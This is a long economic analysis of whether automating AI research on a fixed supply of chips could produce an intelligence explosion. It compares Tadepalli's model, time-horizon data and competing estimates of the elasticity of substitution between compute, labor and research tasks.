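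The table gives R as a multiple of human labor at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 10× human labor | 100× | 10,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labor raises effective labor only from 4.3 to 5.9, because the tasks left to humans limit the total. When AI labor is only ten times human labor, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% does not raise effective labor, because the same AI labor is spread over more tasks.

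Tadepalli puts this into a law of motion in which the growth rate of AI technology, A, is proportional to R^λ/A^β. The exponent β is 1−φ in the earlier notation and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η percent and cuts the human share of tasks by μ percent. AI labor then grows by η percent, while the limit set by human tasks rises by μ/(1−σ) percent. In the long run, effective research labor grows at the slower of these two rates. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

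- λη > β (efficiency)
- λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

If the efficiency condition fails, the supply of AI labor grows too slowly to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if AI can do almost every task. If the capability condition fails, AI labor keeps growing on tasks where it is already abundant, while people can't keep up with the rest. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. When both hold, technology in the model becomes infinite in finite time, even though people always have some tasks left to do. Only the capability condition depends on σ, and a higher σ makes it easier to meet.

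### From task lengths to automated work

Each condition holds if its left-hand side divided by its right-hand side exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates this ratio at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

The efficiency ratio compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of laboratory staff. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth. The most heavily weighted estimate is 3.2-fold growth a year, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. Used alone, it would give a ratio of 1.36. Another estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, is about 9% a year and would give a ratio of 0.1. The average gives a ratio of 1.07, but the estimates differ too much to show whether the true ratio is above 1.

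Calculating the capability ratio requires an estimate of how fast AI is taking over research tasks, which Tadepalli infers from task lengths. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so the automated share is the share of researchers' hours spent on the shorter tasks.

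Tadepalli estimates how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, using 96 METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions. Above four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining human work.

Part of the horizon's growth comes from larger training runs, which would not be possible with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and counts only that part. At that rate, AI would take over about 69% of the remaining human work each year, compared with 92% if the growth of training compute were included.

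This rate is far above Jones and Tonetti's and explains most of the disagreement between the two models. With Tadepalli's other central values unchanged, the capability ratio would still be 1.9 using Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, and 1.35 if tasks couldn't replace one another at all.

Both conditions hold in the 49% of Tadepalli's simulated cases where acceleration becomes self-sustaining. Only the capability condition holds in 37% of all cases, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. None of the cases in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The capability condition is usually met with room to spare at any σ in the range, which is the main reason σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty.

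### How well the rate of automation is known

The estimated rate of automation is based on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. Fitting the curve from one hour upward lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. If the other central values stay the same, the lower exponent gives a capability ratio of about 1.4 at σ = 0.61 but below 0.8 at σ = 0.3.

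A task's length may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they require little outside context. A quick decision about which line of research to drop may be harder for AI than a week of programming.

Anthropic now directly measures how much of its AI research is done by AI. According to Tadepalli, the company sorts the work into 378 kinds of task, weights each by staff time and rates how far AI has automated it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of this work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

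The human share thus fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a pace that would halve it every year. This is very fast by historical standards but well short of the 92% annual fall that time horizons imply. If software accounts for 46% of this fall, as Tadepalli assumes for the time horizon, the capability ratio is about 0.95 at σ = 0.61, just too low for an explosion. The ratio would be 0.5 at σ = 0.3 and 2.2 at σ = 0.83. On these figures, whether the capability condition holds would depend on σ, so the small role of σ in Tadepalli's results depends on automation being as fast as the time horizons suggest.

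The record covers only five months at one company. The measure also leaves out work that AI mostly does under closer supervision, so AI's true contribution may be larger and may have grown at a different rate.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. Human attention has become the bottleneck, as the weak-link view would predict. Employees have responded by building tools that track what the agents do, which automates part of the monitoring.

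Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of how tight this bottleneck is. Suppose AI can do 26% of research tasks, AI labor is six times human labor, and an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a researcher's. At σ = 0.61, effective research labor is then 2.0 times human labor. Unlimited AI labor would raise this only to 2.2, while automating 50% of tasks would raise it to 3.8. On these assumptions, a laboratory today would gain more from AI that can do new tasks than from cheaper AI. Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle applies to the long run, when AI can do most tasks.

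### The last tasks

Tadepalli assumes that each 1% improvement in technology removes the same percentage of the remaining human work, however little is left. If the last tasks are the hardest, this percentage will fall over time, and the capability condition could hold at first and later fail. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back progress. METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including bottlenecks on data and experiments, but does not consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

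*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives one reason to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly. In its model, AI learns each task from data that the economy generates by doing it. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls only as a power of time. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, for example, it halves between the first year and the second, then takes two more years to halve again, and four more to halve after that. People keep the last tasks because using scarce computing power on them would cost more than paying someone.

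Complementarity speeds up automation in this model. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy does more of the tasks AI does poorly, which produces the data AI needs to learn them. Growth still becomes explosive if the economy keeps adding capital. A laboratory with fixed chips is closer to the case without new capital, so the slow finish matters more for an explosion driven by software alone.

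Automation could fall short of the conditions and still speed up research greatly for a while. If AI took over 95% of research tasks and no more, effective research labor could grow to 72 times human labor at σ = 0.3 and about 2,200 times at σ = 0.61. The laboratory would also need enough chips to supply that much AI labor and enough experiment compute to use it.

New automation also takes time to arrive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time from one round of improvement to the next the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum, AI can't become infinitely capable in a finite time, however much each round improves it, though growth may still be faster than exponential. In one of Ord's examples, AI doubles computing speed in two years. The faster AI makes the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If this pattern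 continued, speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would instead grow sixteenfold a year from the middle of the fourth year. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, although laboratories can improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

Tadepalli's model leaves out two things that could change the answer in opposite directions. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker on that task, so it cannot produce an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. It also omits experiment compute, so both of its conditions could hold while a shortage of experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu study, held research back. Tadepalli does consider experiments when measuring past research inputs. Counting them raises the growth of inputs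 from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year and lowers the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.8.

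## Different elasticities that go by the same name

Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, Tadepalli uses 0.61, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. All three could be right, because they describe different pairs of inputs. Forethought's σ is for substitution between compute and research labor, while the other two are for substitution between tasks. Epoch AI does disagree with Forethought about the same pair of inputs, but it takes its value of 0.7 from a study of capital and labor in factories.

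Writers on AI use σ for at least six quantities.

| Elasticity | Inputs | Output | Time span | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital–labor | Machines and buildings; workers | Goods and services | Years to decades | Mostly 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Task | One task; another task | Goods and services, or research | While machines do the same set of tasks | 0.2 to 0.67, assumed |
| Within-task | AI; people | One kind of task | Once AI can do the task | Infinite, assumed |
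| Compute–labor | Research compute; research labor | Research effort | Time a laboratory needs to change its mix | 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu) |
| Frontier-experiment | Number of near-frontier experiments; research labor | Research effort | The same | About 0 (Whitfill and Wu) |
| Algorithm–compute | Algorithmic efficiency; training compute | A model's capability | One training run | 1, assumed |

Jones and Tonetti treat AI and people as perfect substitutes within a task, as does Tadepalli, so the elasticity within a task is infinite in their models. The elasticity between tasks is a separate quantity, so evidence that AI can replace programmers at writing code doesn't show that more code can replace good decisions about what to test.

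The compute–labor and frontier-experiment elasticities differ in how they count compute. A near-frontier experiment might use 1% of a laboratory's compute. If the laboratory triples both its chips and the size of its experiments, it has three times the compute but can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

The algorithm–compute elasticity describes how well algorithms replace training compute once a laboratory has discovered them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Tenfold better algorithms then help as much as tenfold training compute, so σ equals 1. Their example is that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. But researchers may have needed many experiments to find those algorithms, which this elasticity does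 not measure.

Even algorithms and training compute may be imperfect substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If so, the value of a better algorithm depends on how much training compute a laboratory has.

### What economists have measured

Most of the numbers in this debate come from research on capital and labor. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. If each study counts equally, the average σ is 0.9. But less precise estimates tend to be larger, which suggests that researchers are more likely to publish an imprecise estimate if it is large. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5.

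Giving more weight to better methods lowers the estimate again, to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% interval. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about which methods are best, but to reach 0.3 they need only prefer methods that compare industries instead of countries and that account for how firms choose capital as well as labor. The earlier correction to 0.5 doesn't depend on either preference.

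If these values applied to AI research, with γ = 0.5, the ceiling would be 512 at σ = 0.9, 2 at 0.5 and 1.3 at 0.3. The value 0.3 is below the range of economic estimates that Forethought uses, 0.45 to 0.87.

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) bases its estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor on wage differences between parts of the United States. Machines cost roughly the same everywhere, so a factory in a high-wage area pays more for labor relative to capital. The factory-level estimates come from Raval's earlier work, which compared factories in the same industry across areas with different wages, using census data on more than 180,000 factories per census year. Most of these estimates are between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, a factory facing 10% higher wages uses about 4% more capital per worker.

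High wages could also reflect unusual workers or technology, which would distort the comparison. As a check, Raval used only the wage differences that go with climate and geography, since people accept lower pay to live in pleasant places. The estimates stayed in a similar range.

For manufacturing as a whole, Oberfield and Raval put σ at 0.5 to 0.7. This is higher than for a single factory because, when wages rise, factories that rely on machines can undercut the others and win some of their business. This shift in business accounts for about a third of the substitution in the sector.

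Alwyn Young's elasticity estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which Jones and Tonetti cite, comes from data on US industries. Young fitted a nested CES function, with separate elasticities at different levels, to describe how firms combine capital, labor and the goods they buy from other firms.

The elasticity also depends on the kind of capital. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian finds that information technology and intellectual property together are substitutes for labor in a panel of European countries, while traditional capital is a complement. Chips are more like the first group than like factory machinery. But Jones and Tonetti infer a σ below 1 from the falling share of US income that goes to the owners of computers. Economists therefore don't agree on whether σ is above or below 1 for computers in the wider economy.

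### Why tasks substitute less easily than capital and labor

The capital–labor elasticity is an upper bound on the task elasticity because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, firms also automate more tasks when wages rise. The effect can be large even if firms automate few additional tasks.

Suppose a firm has 100 equally costly tasks. Machines do 50 of them, people do the other 50, and the task elasticity is 0.3. Wages then rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If the division of tasks stays the same, capital per worker rises by about 3%. If the firm also moves one task from people to machines, capital rises by another 2% and labor falls by 2%, so capital per worker rises by about 7% in total. An economist who sees only the totals would estimate a σ of about 0.7.

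If Gechert and colleagues are right that the capital–labor elasticity is only 0.3, the task elasticity should be below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. The 0.2 in their later draft fits better.

The bound relates two elasticities for the same firms or industries. It does not limit how well research labor can substitute for experiment compute in a laboratory.

### New methods and the long run

Substitution may also become easier once people invent new ways of working. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Charles Jones (2003) proposes a production function in which σ is below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run. In standard theory, steady growth with rapidly falling computer prices requires σ = 1, which would keep capital's share of income constant. Jones's function also lets that share drift and fluctuate, as it does in many countries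 and industries.

In Forethought's account of the hypothesis, an influx of workers isn't much use at first because there is too little equipment for them. Later, firms invent processes that suit the new ratio of workers to equipment, and the shortage matters less.

For example, suppose a laboratory can choose among many research methods, each of which needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions, so that σ is 0 for any single method. A method that gets twice the results from each chip gets half the results from each researcher. If the laboratory gets ten times the researchers but no more chips, its old method produces nothing extra. Switching to a method that gets 3.2 times the results from each chip raises output 3.2-fold and uses all the researchers. This is the gain that σ = 1 implies with γ = 0.5, although σ is still 0 for each method.

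With a thousand times the researchers, the laboratory would need a method that gets 32 times the results from each chip. Nobody knows whether such methods exist, and Jones's hypothesis can't settle the question because it came from economies where capital and labor changed gradually.

Oberfield and Raval reach a more cautious conclusion about innovation. In their model, changes in wages lead inventors to develop different technologies. If σ is below 1 with existing technology, it ends up between that value and 1 after inventors have responded. This gives a forecaster a reason to raise an estimate of 0.6 toward 1, but no reason to raise it above 1.

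Inventing new methods took human firms years or decades. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks, so the long-run σ would apply almost immediately. This depends on how much of the reorganization is thinking rather than running experiments. To find out whether a small experiment can replace a large one, for example, a laboratory has to run both and compare the results.

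Suppose people would need five years to reorganize AI research and would spend one of those years waiting for experiments. AI researchers who think 30 times as fast would finish the thinking in less than two months but would still need about 14 months in total, so a forecaster should use the short-run σ for at least the first year. If the experiments took only three months, the total would be about five months, and σ could rise within the first year.

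### Five questions to ask about a cited value

1. Which two inputs does it compare? "Compute" can mean the chips that run AI researchers or the chips that test their ideas.
2. Which output does it concern? In US manufacturing, σ is 0.3 to 0.5 for one factory but 0.5 to 0.7 for the whole sector.
3. Over what span of time? When Oberfield and Raval followed individual factories, σ was 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 after the factories had fully adjusted.
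4. Over what range of ratios? According to Forethought, studies often cover a twofold range, while automated research could bring a thousandfold change.
5. Can the methods of production change? If they can, σ may be closer to 1.

### A manufacturing value in AI research

Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 working paper, an earlier version of the published article. The estimate is based on wage differences that are long-lasting but small compared with a thousandfold change in research labor. It also takes existing technology as given.

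Oberfield and Raval later revised the number in their published article, where they estimate σ separately for each census year and find that it falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. A single laboratory may also be more like one factory than like the whole sector, unless it can easily shift toward research that needs fewer chips. Even someone who considers manufacturing a good guide to AI research could therefore defend a value well below 0.7.

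The table compares these values with Whitfill and Wu's direct estimates, which Tadepalli quotes. It gives the speed of research as a multiple of its starting speed, with γ = 0.5 and compute held constant.

| Quantity | σ | Labor ×10 | Labor ×1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, as cited by Epoch AI | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| US manufacturing in 2007 | 0.54 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
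| One factory | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Research compute and labor | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
| Near-frontier experiments and labor | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Replacing the manufacturing value with a direct estimate either removes the ceiling or rules out any speed-up, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Studies of factories provide no evidence on that question, so the manufacturing value isn't a sensible compromise, even though it falls between the two results.

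### An economy-wide value in a model of a laboratory

Nobody has estimated the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the value of 0.61 from *GATE*. *GATE* bases that value on estimates of substitution between capital and labor across the whole economy, while Tadepalli applies it to tasks within a laboratory.

The first move probably makes the value too high, because the capital–labor elasticity is an upper bound on the task elasticity. The second could make it too high or too low. Research tasks might be easier to substitute than tasks in the wider economy, since a researcher can sometimes avoid a difficult experiment by thinking harder. They might also be harder to substitute, because faster programming can't make up for testing the wrong idea.

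Tadepalli tests a range of 0 to 0.83, which also mixes different quantities. The upper end comes from *GATE*, and the lower end is based on Whitfill and Wu's result for near-frontier experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges that their estimates are only indirect evidence about the task elasticity.

If AI can do 90% of research tasks, unlimited AI labor raises effective research labor 366-fold at σ = 0.61, but only 27-fold at 0.3. This difference could greatly affect a forecast of the next few years, even if acceleration can still become self-sustaining in the long run at the lower value.

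### A small effect of one elasticity mistaken for a small effect of another

Tadepalli traces 2% of the uncertainty to σ, but this σ is the task elasticity, so the result doesn't show that compute bottlenecks hardly matter. A simple extension of the model roughly shows how much the compute–labor elasticity could matter. Suppose research effort combines the model's research labor with a fixed amount of experiment compute, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If the compute–labor elasticity is above 1, acceleration still becomes self-sustaining in 49% of cases, because labor can eventually replace compute.

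If the elasticity is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by only 0.5%. Tadepalli's ratios for efficiency and capability then both have to exceed 2 instead of 1. The smaller of the two has a median of 0.99 and a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.21, so only about 4% of cases would meet that threshold.

None of the cases pass if the compute–labor elasticity is below 1, but research could still speed up for years if it is only slightly below 1.

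## Estimates from laboratory spending and research data

The elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labor is the most important one for forecasting research on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to measure it, using what four AI laboratories paid for staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was far above 1 when they measured compute in calculations and close to 0 when they measured it in experiments.

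### How purchases reveal σ

Whitfill and Wu start from the condition for lowest cost, which links w/r, the price of labor relative to compute, to K/L, the amount of compute per researcher. Solving it for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(γ/(1−γ))

Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all the research before 2025, so human staff, H, replaces L. If γ is constant, the last term is also constant, and a plot of ln(K/H) against ln(w/r) is a straight line with slope σ.

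Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages. At σ = 0.5, the laboratory buys 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, and the ratio of compute spending to wages falls to about a third of its previous level. At σ = 1, it buys ten times as much per researcher, and the ratio stays the same. At σ = 2, it buys a hundred times as much per researcher, and the ratio rises tenfold.

### Four laboratories over ten years

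The data run to 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, although these periods add up to only 25. They give each firm its own constant, so the estimate depends only on changes within each firm over time.

Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from sales or office staff. The most reliable wage data come from DeepMind's financial statements for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and visa data. For compute prices, they used cloud rental rates for the chips each firm was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

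Research compute is the least reliable variable. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for every firm in every year as a third of the total training compute of the firm's notable models that year. They took this ratio from press reports that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

With compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when simulated errors in the data are included. The larger standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

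In their second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is research compute divided by training compute and multiplied by a constant. The constant allows for experiments smaller than a full training run. The price of an experiment then rises with the size of the largest models, and the equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln(T) + constant

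where T is training compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with simulated errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is well within the margin of error around 0. The wider interval reaches up to about 0.7, so it doesn't quite rule out the value that Epoch AI took from manufacturing.

### One fact behind both answers

Suppose that over some years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much training compute, and a laboratory's staff grows tenfold. If research compute stays at a third of training compute, it also grows 1,000-fold, or a hundredfold per employee. A hundredfold increase in response to a tenfold fall in relative price implies a σ of 2.

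Counting near-frontier experiments instead gives a σ of 0.5. Each experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments hasn't changed while the staff has grown tenfold, so experiments per employee have fallen tenfold in response to a hundredfold rise in their relative price.

Both calculations use the same laboratory spending data, in which the compute bill grew ten times as fast as the wage bill. Compute must be a good substitute for labor if it got cheaper and still took a growing share of the budget. But if experiments got more expensive and took a growing share, they must be hard to replace with labor.

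### How far the one-third assumption decides the result

Dividing training compute by three in every year holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. The table shows what the same example would imply if the number of experiments had changed.

| Near-frontier experiments | σ with compute as input | σ with experiments as input |
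|---|---|---|
| Fall to a tenth | 1 | 1 |
| Stay constant, as assumed | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rise tenfold | 3 | 0 |

The two answers would converge on 1 if the ratio of research compute to training compute fell, and would move further apart if it rose.

Later evidence shows that the assumed ratio of one third was wrong. The reported research cost covered only part of what OpenAI spent that year, and Epoch AI doesn't know how the company separates research from training. Whitfill and Wu also took their training compute from a database of released models, so it mostly covers final runs. By Denain and Wu's figures, other research and development cost about 9 times as much as final runs at OpenAI, 7 times as much at Z.ai and 3 times as much at MiniMax. Not all of that money paid for experiments, but the ratio is probably still many times one third.

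A critic calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method values OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that an error in the level does no harm if it is the same factor every year, since it then changes only the constant. This is correct, but it requires that the factor didn't grow or shrink as compute got cheaper.

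There is little evidence on how laboratories divide research compute between development and final training. At the Allen Institute for AI, Morrison and colleagues found that development's share of compute rose from about 50% to 82% between model generations, so the ratio of development to final training rose more than fourfold. Davidson guesses that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen slightly over the past decade. OpenAI's priorities can change quickly. Research and development took about half of its compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But these figures only separate research from serving customers and don't show how OpenAI divided its research compute.

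The assumption causes a second problem in the regression. Since K is a third of T, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. Subtracting ln(T) from both sides leaves headcount as the only quantity to explain. The estimate of −0.10 then means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was about 0.1% higher when wages were 1% higher relative to compute prices. The estimate contains no independent information about how much compute went to research. The repeated variable also helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

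It also weakens an argument for the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ a great deal, which shouldn't happen if the first version were correct. But training compute here is three times the research compute on the other side of the equation, so adding it would probably change the estimate even if the first version were correct.

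Growth rates give a rough check on the estimate of 0 for σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and growth in headcount of two- to threefold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. If the number of near-frontier experiments was constant, these rates imply a σ between about 0.4 and 0.8, even if the price of compute didn't fall relative to wages. Any such fall makes σ higher, because the cost of an experiment then rises more slowly. Assuming a constant number of experiments therefore gives a σ below 1 on most of these figures, but not 0. The regression gives 0 because it attributes most of the growth in staff to training compute and estimates σ from the rest.

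### Other choices of data

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Data | σ with compute as input | σ with experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
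| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices another way moves σ from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89). With γ = 0.5 and compute fixed, a thousand times the labor would make research about 330 times faster if σ is 2.58, but only 16 times faster if σ is 0.89. The estimate for 2020 onward, the period most like the present, is too imprecise to tell whether σ is above or below 1.

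The last row is meant to address simultaneity, the possibility that prices and purchases both respond to something else. For example, if AI research became more productive, laboratories might have both bid up wages and given each researcher more compute, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price ratio predicted by local wages for skilled workers, since those wages shouldn't depend on how a laboratory does research. The prediction is strong for the first version but falls just short of the usual standard for the second.

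Using local wages doesn't solve the problem of a shared trend. Compute got cheaper throughout the decade, so anything else that steadily raised compute per researcher would look like a response to price. The regression assumes that γ, the weight of compute in research, stayed constant. Suppose compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ was really 1. If γ rose from 5% to 67% over the same years, compute per researcher would have risen 380-fold, the same increase that a constant γ and a σ of 2.58 would produce. Machine learning did come to rely much more on large-scale computation in this period, so a rise in γ is plausible, though not necessarily one of this size.

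If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment, then the price of useful compute fell faster than chip rents did, and laboratories got more of it than the data show. Whitfill and Wu accepted this when critics raised it. Adjusting both price and quantity for the gain moves the first estimate toward 1. For example, if compute per researcher rose 380-fold while its relative price fell tenfold, the implied σ is 2.58, but it falls to 1.8 if algorithms also became ten times as efficient. The second estimate doesn't change, because better algorithms also allow larger effective training runs, and the two effects cancel.

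### Staff, salaries and the assumption of lowest cost

Headcount includes everyone on the payroll, which doesn't bias the estimates if researchers were always the same fraction of staff. That fraction probably fell once the laboratories had products to sell. If so, research labor grew more slowly than headcount, and correcting for this would widen the gap between the two estimates.

The regression also treats every employee as equally capable. A critic objected that faster or smarter researchers might replace compute even if more researchers couldn't, and that laboratories can hardly get such improvements by hiring. Whitfill and Wu agreed that their model leaves this out. Automated research labor could become both faster and smarter, so past hiring may be a poor guide to how well it would replace compute.

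Another critic doubted that laboratories minimize their costs. The critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it 1.18-fold. Labor's output elasticity would then be about 2.5 times that of compute, and a cost-minimizing company would spend 2.5 times as much on labor as on compute. The critic thought Anthropic spent only about 0.28 times as much, roughly a ninth of the cost-minimizing ratio.

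Whitfill and Wu answered with OpenAI's 2024 figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. These give a ratio of 0.7 and reduce the discrepancy to less than fourfold. But they conceded the wider point. A laboratory that expands very fast has to pay for recruitment and reorganization as well as wages, and a large buyer of chips may get a discount. If these costs or discounts changed over the decade, measured wages and rents don't reflect the prices laboratories faced, and the estimates of σ are biased. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

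### An earlier estimate from computer vision

Three years before Whitfill and Wu's study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) found a σ very close to 1. It used data on models published between 2012 and 2021 for two standard tests of computer vision, image classification and object detection. It related each model's improvement over earlier ones to the compute the model used and the skill of the researchers who built it.

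One study measured researchers' skill by training a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network reduced the track records of each paper's authors to a single number, which served as the measure of skill, and used it to predict the paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference.

Besiroglu and colleagues first assumed that σ is 1. They then added the square of the difference between log skill and log compute to the equation, a term that should have no effect if σ is 1. The resulting estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1 and are slightly above it where the data are best.

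Comparing teams that published in the same year avoids much of the shared trend in Whitfill and Wu's data. But the data count only the compute each published model used and omit the experiments that led to it, so this σ isn't quite the one a forecaster needs. The method is also an approximation that works best near σ = 1, and skill has no natural unit, which makes any distance from 1 hard to interpret.

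Besiroglu and colleagues infer from the same data that a cost-minimizing research team would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that the share at AI laboratories in 2024 was 59% to 75%. These figures describe different kinds of research, but we would expect such a difference if γ had risen. In that case, part of Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 would reflect the rise in γ rather than substitution.

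### Returns to research after counting compute

Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to research, r, rather than σ, and then asked how much of those returns would remain if only labor could grow. Their main approach uses the number of papers in a field as a proxy for research effort. It produced the values Tadepalli lists for computer vision (1.26) and language models (1.89). The central value for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, is also above 1.

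A count of language-model papers leaves out much of the relevant research, such as the work in computer vision that produced residual connections, a technique language models now use. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.96. This measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside research. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r is higher.

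If σ is 1 and compute is fixed, a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by only a third of a percent, so Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three.

| Estimate | r (range) | r on fixed compute, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.63 (0.36–1.07) |
| Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.42 (0.24–0.70) |
| OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | 0.32 |

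All the central values are below 1, so software progress on fixed chips would not keep accelerating, although the top of the range for language models is above 1. The cut is right only if σ = 1. In the long run, it is too large if σ is above 1 and too small if σ is below 1.

The size of the cut in r depends on compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries give a share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill also got 75% by counting only research staff, adding pay in shares and using a broader definition of research spending, and they took the average. If the $1 billion was only half of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year, as Epoch AI assumes, the first calculation gives 74%. Counting all R&D compute except final training runs gives 87%, which would cut r more than sevenfold.

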